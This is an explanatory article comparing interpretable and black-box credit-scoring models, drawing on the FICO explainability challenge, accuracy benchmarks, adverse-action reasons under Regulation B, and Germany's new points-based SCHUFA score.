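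A sparse tree reaches each decision through a few yes-or-no questions about the applicant. If the tree has only a dozen end points, the answers along the applicant's route are a complete account of the decision. A rule set is similar, and denies anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule.

Direction constraints are also becoming standard in boosted credit models. They prevent some strange results, but a model with hundreds of trees is still unreadable even if every effect runs in the expected direction.

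### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO challenged researchers to predict which homeowners would fall behind on a home-equity credit line and explain the predictions. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the data as applications for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, with 23 inputs from credit bureau files. For some of the inputs, FICO required that the estimated risk either never fall or never rise as the input increased. About half of the applicants fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

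Chen's team entered a two-layer additive model and won FICO's recognition award. The model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as delinquencies and length of credit history. Within each group, it adds up points like those for the outside risk score and converts the total into a probability of default, as if the file contained nothing else. The second layer combines the ten results:

log-odds = constant + weight × (probability from group 1) + … + weight × (probability from group 10)

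Each group has its own weight, which cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues compared the model with many others, using both the raw inputs and inputs sorted into bands. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. XGBoost is a widely used program for building boosted trees.

| Model | Accuracy, raw inputs | Accuracy, bands | AUC, raw inputs | AUC, bands |
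|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | – | 0.806 |
| One-layer additive model | – | 73.6% | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.750 | 0.800 |

The two-layer model came first on both measures, but its lead over XGBoost on banded inputs was much smaller than the variation between test samples, which was about two percentage points of accuracy. The safe conclusion is that this readable model did as well as the black boxes. The one-layer model, essentially a scorecard with direction constraints, did almost as well.

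Sorting the inputs into bands helped every model, which is odd for boosted trees because they choose their own thresholds. The versions with raw inputs may have been poorly tuned, so the comparison on banded inputs is fairer.

An even simpler entry won first place in FICO's empirical evaluation. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The test favored short rules because the evaluators gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out those predictions.

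The rules would be less useful to a lender than their accuracy suggests. When Chen and colleagues tested the same rule-learning method, it reached 71.1% accuracy but an AUC of only 0.621. The AUC is probably low because a rule set sorts applicants into two groups and cannot rank them within each group. A lender could not use it to set a 10% cutoff or to charge riskier borrowers more.

The challenge also suited simple models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the paper on the two-layer entry, points out that each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful, and argues that most methods perform almost equally well on such data.

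### Where black boxes do better

Boosted trees have won by more in other comparisons. On the LendingClub loans that Geng and colleagues used to test language models, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.38 for boosted trees and 0.27 for logistic regression. To calculate it, researchers go down the list of borrowers from the riskiest, as rated by the model, and record what share of those flagged so far defaulted. About 14% of the borrowers defaulted, so a random ranking would score about 0.14. Boosted trees beat that score by nearly twice as much as logistic regression did.

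The boosted trees in the FinRegLab tests also beat logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.82, but they used many more inputs, which may explain part of the gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many smaller models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC.

But plain logistic regression is the weakest interpretable model to compare against, because it allows each input only a straight-line effect. On the FICO data, sorting the inputs into bands raised its AUC by three points, which matches the low end of the gain from ensembles in the 2015 benchmark. Geng and colleagues did not test a constrained scorecard or a generalised additive model, so their result doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing a good interpretable model.

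Recent tests of additive models are encouraging, though not specific to credit. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new additive model on a large collection of datasets. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods, though a ranking doesn't show how much less accurate it was than the leaders. The paper also reports that additive structure helps when new data differ from the training data, as may happen to lenders when a recession changes how borrowers behave.

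*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the best benchmark on credit data. It compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The strongest on average were TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, two neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of artificial datasets. A lender gives such a network a table of past borrowers and the new applicants, and gets predictions without further training. Their advantage was largest when there were few records or few defaults.

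They are also harder to read than boosted trees. A boosted model is a fixed set of trees, but these predictions depend on a general-purpose network and on every past borrower in the table. Replacing some of those borrowers could change an applicant's result even if the network and her file stayed the same. Such a network could improve accuracy most for a small lender with little data, which may also be the least able to check its explanations.

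Baesens and colleagues also cite several studies in which interpretable methods, including additive models, lost little accuracy. A lender that wants more accuracy can use a hybrid model. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* describes one that keeps a logistic regression and adds a separate correction for more complicated patterns. The weight of the correction depends on how uncertain the regression is about the applicant, and the lender can calculate how much of each prediction comes from the regression. The lender still has to explain a black box, but only for applicants whose approval the correction turns into a denial.

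### What is a point of accuracy worth?

A rough calculation can put these differences into loans. Suppose that 15% of 100,000 applicants would default and the lender approves the 80,000 with the lowest estimated risk. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

| AUC | Defaults among 80,000 loans | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6,860 | 8.6% |
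| 0.81 | 6,630 | 8.3% |
| 0.82 | 6,390 | 8.0% |
| 0.87 | 5,100 | 6.4% |

If each default costs $5,000, improving the AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 saves the lender about $1.2 million, or $14 per loan. Improving it from 0.82 to 0.87 saves about $6.4 million, or $80 per loan.

A lender could reasonably give up $14 per loan to avoid validating a black box and its explanations and to reduce the risk of sending applicants false reasons, but giving up $80 would be much harder to justify. General claims about whether interpretable models are as accurate are little help with this decision, so the lender should build the best interpretable model it can and measure the gap on its own applicants before deciding.

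### Does a readable model explain itself?

An additive model gives each input's exact contribution, so a lender doesn't need to estimate it by sampling or by fitting a surrogate. But exact contributions can still be hard to understand. A model with 652 inputs would have 652 curves, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Grouping the inputs, as Chen and colleagues did, makes the model easier to follow but doesn't make the individual inputs clearer.

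The outside risk score in the FICO data, for example, combines many other risk markers into one number. The two-layer model shows exactly how many points an applicant gets for a score of 33, but not why her score is 33. A lender that cited this score in a notice would come close to telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score, which Regulation B does not accept as a reason.

Correlated inputs are also a problem because they can make individual weights misleading. Suppose a scorecard adds 0.4 to an applicant's risk score for each inquiry in the past six months and subtracts 0.1 for each inquiry in the past twelve. A new inquiry counts in both periods, so it adds 0.3, although someone reading the second weight alone might conclude that inquiries lower risk. An applicant with five inquiries, all in the past six months, gets +2.0 and −0.5, which the lender should report as a single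 factor worth +1.5.

Sudjianto and Burakov add that the points for a characteristic don't measure how much it reveals about default. Late payments, inquiries and utilisation can all be signs of the same financial trouble. Once a lender knows about the first two, utilisation may add little information about default, even if the model gives it many points. The points are still the right basis for a notice, which has to describe the model, but an applicant could easily mistake them for a measure of how risky her card balance is.

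Choosing reasons from a readable model requires a reference profile, as it does with the three-characteristic scorecard under Regulation B. Chen and colleagues demonstrate their method on an applicant with a 95.2% risk of default. The method selects the two groups of factors that contribute most, delinquencies (1.973) and length of credit history (1.947), then the two largest factors within each.

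This method in effect compares the applicant with someone whose probability of default is zero in every group. If a typical approved applicant got 0.9 for delinquencies and 0.5 for credit history, the gaps between the two applicants would be 1.07 and 1.45, and credit history would come first. The third and fourth reasons also repeat each other, since one is that the applicant's accounts are on average 48 months old or less and the other is that they are on average 69 months old or less.

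Chen and colleagues also add post-hoc summaries to their readable model. A separate program looks for patterns in the model's predictions. For example, the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts were on average less than 48 months old. Each summary is true of past cases, but unlike a formal sufficient reason, it doesn't guarantee that a future applicant who fits the pattern will get the same prediction.

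### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Retraining a black box can change the leading reason without changing the model's accuracy, and the same can happen with readable models. Consider two scorecards:

- Scorecard A: log-odds = −4 + 2 (if utilisation is high) + 0.5 (if there are many inquiries)
- Scorecard B: log-odds = −4 + 0.5 (if utilisation is high) + 2 (if there are many inquiries)

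Suppose 96% of applicants have either both problems or neither. The two scorecards give all of them identical scores, so the scorecards can differ in accuracy only on the other 4%. An applicant with both problems has log-odds of −1.5 under both scorecards, and the lender denies her. When she is compared with an applicant who has neither problem, the main reason for her denial is utilisation under scorecard A and inquiries under scorecard B.

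Because both scorecards are interpretable, both reasons are faithful. The reason an applicant receives can still be arbitrary, though, because a slightly different sample of past borrowers could have led the lender to choose the other scorecard.

Statisticians call a collection of equally accurate models a Rashomon set. Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain at least one interpretable model. A lender can also choose the model in the set whose decisions have the most sensible basis.

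It is less clear how often this happens with real applicants. On the FICO data, several very different models were about equally accurate, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the reasons each model would produce. The fourth most important input often differed among Lin and Wang's retrained models, but those were boosted trees rather than readable models.

### Germany's readable credit score

The largest recent move to a readable score is in Germany, where the credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people. On 17 March 2026, it introduced a score with twelve criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. SCHUFA says consumers can add up the points themselves and companies see the same score. According to taz's *Miete, Kredite und Handyverträge*, about a quarter of the companies that buy scores from SCHUFA were using the new one at launch.

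mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points. The maximum is 999, and a score of at least 776 is "excellent", the top class. A person with 747 points could have this record:

| Criterion | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| More than three non-bank inquiries in the past year | 0 | 99 |
| An instalment loan with at least six years left | 0 | 61 |
| No mortgage | 0 | 55 |
| Instalment loan not yet repaid | 0 | 19 |
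| One new instalment loan in the past year | 48 | 66 |
| The other seven criteria | 699 | 699 |
| Total | 747 | 999 |

A lender that accepted only the top class would refuse this person. Even with every number public, the lender would have to choose a comparison to explain the refusal. The lack of a mortgage is the third-largest reason when the person is compared with a perfect score, but it is not a reason when they are compared with an accepted applicant who also has no mortgage.

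The design made SCHUFA's new score less accurate than it could have been. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported before the launch that SCHUFA was keeping logistic regression, had rejected AI models as too hard to explain, and had removed interactions between factors as far as possible. A credit card application affected the old score through six factors, but would affect the new one through only two or three. A SCHUFA manager said that newer data alone would have made the score significantly better, but that dropping inputs that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, had cancelled out the gain. SCHUFA had not yet settled on the final model, and the article gives no accuracy figures.

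Courts may have encouraged SCHUFA's move to a new score but did not start it, since SCHUFA had been working on the score since 2022. A consumer lawyer interviewed in Leitz's *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score* attributes the change to the European court's ruling of February 2025, presumably the Dun & Bradstreet case.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints from the first three months after the score was made readable. The cases were selected as especially striking, so they don't show how common such problems are. Some people said they could not find out why their rating had fallen when the new system started. The new points cannot fully explain the drop, because it also depends on the old score, whose formula was much harder to follow.

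Other complaints were about the criteria themselves. One person with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts scored 695, which is only "acceptable", because none of the criteria measures savings. Someone else asked what their flat had to do with their finances, since living at the same address for 20 years earns up to 94 points. These people understood what the score was based on but disagreed with the choice of criteria. A faithful explanation allowed them to raise that objection, but could not justify the criteria.

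SCHUFA also still sells scores that are harder to follow. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Banks request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one would replace six older industry scores by the end of 2028. Hampel and Heck, in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, point out that SCHUFA's press release in the spring began with the words "one score".

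Lenders also consider information that SCHUFA's score leaves out, such as income, so a rejected applicant may be able to recalculate her score exactly and still not know why the bank refused her.
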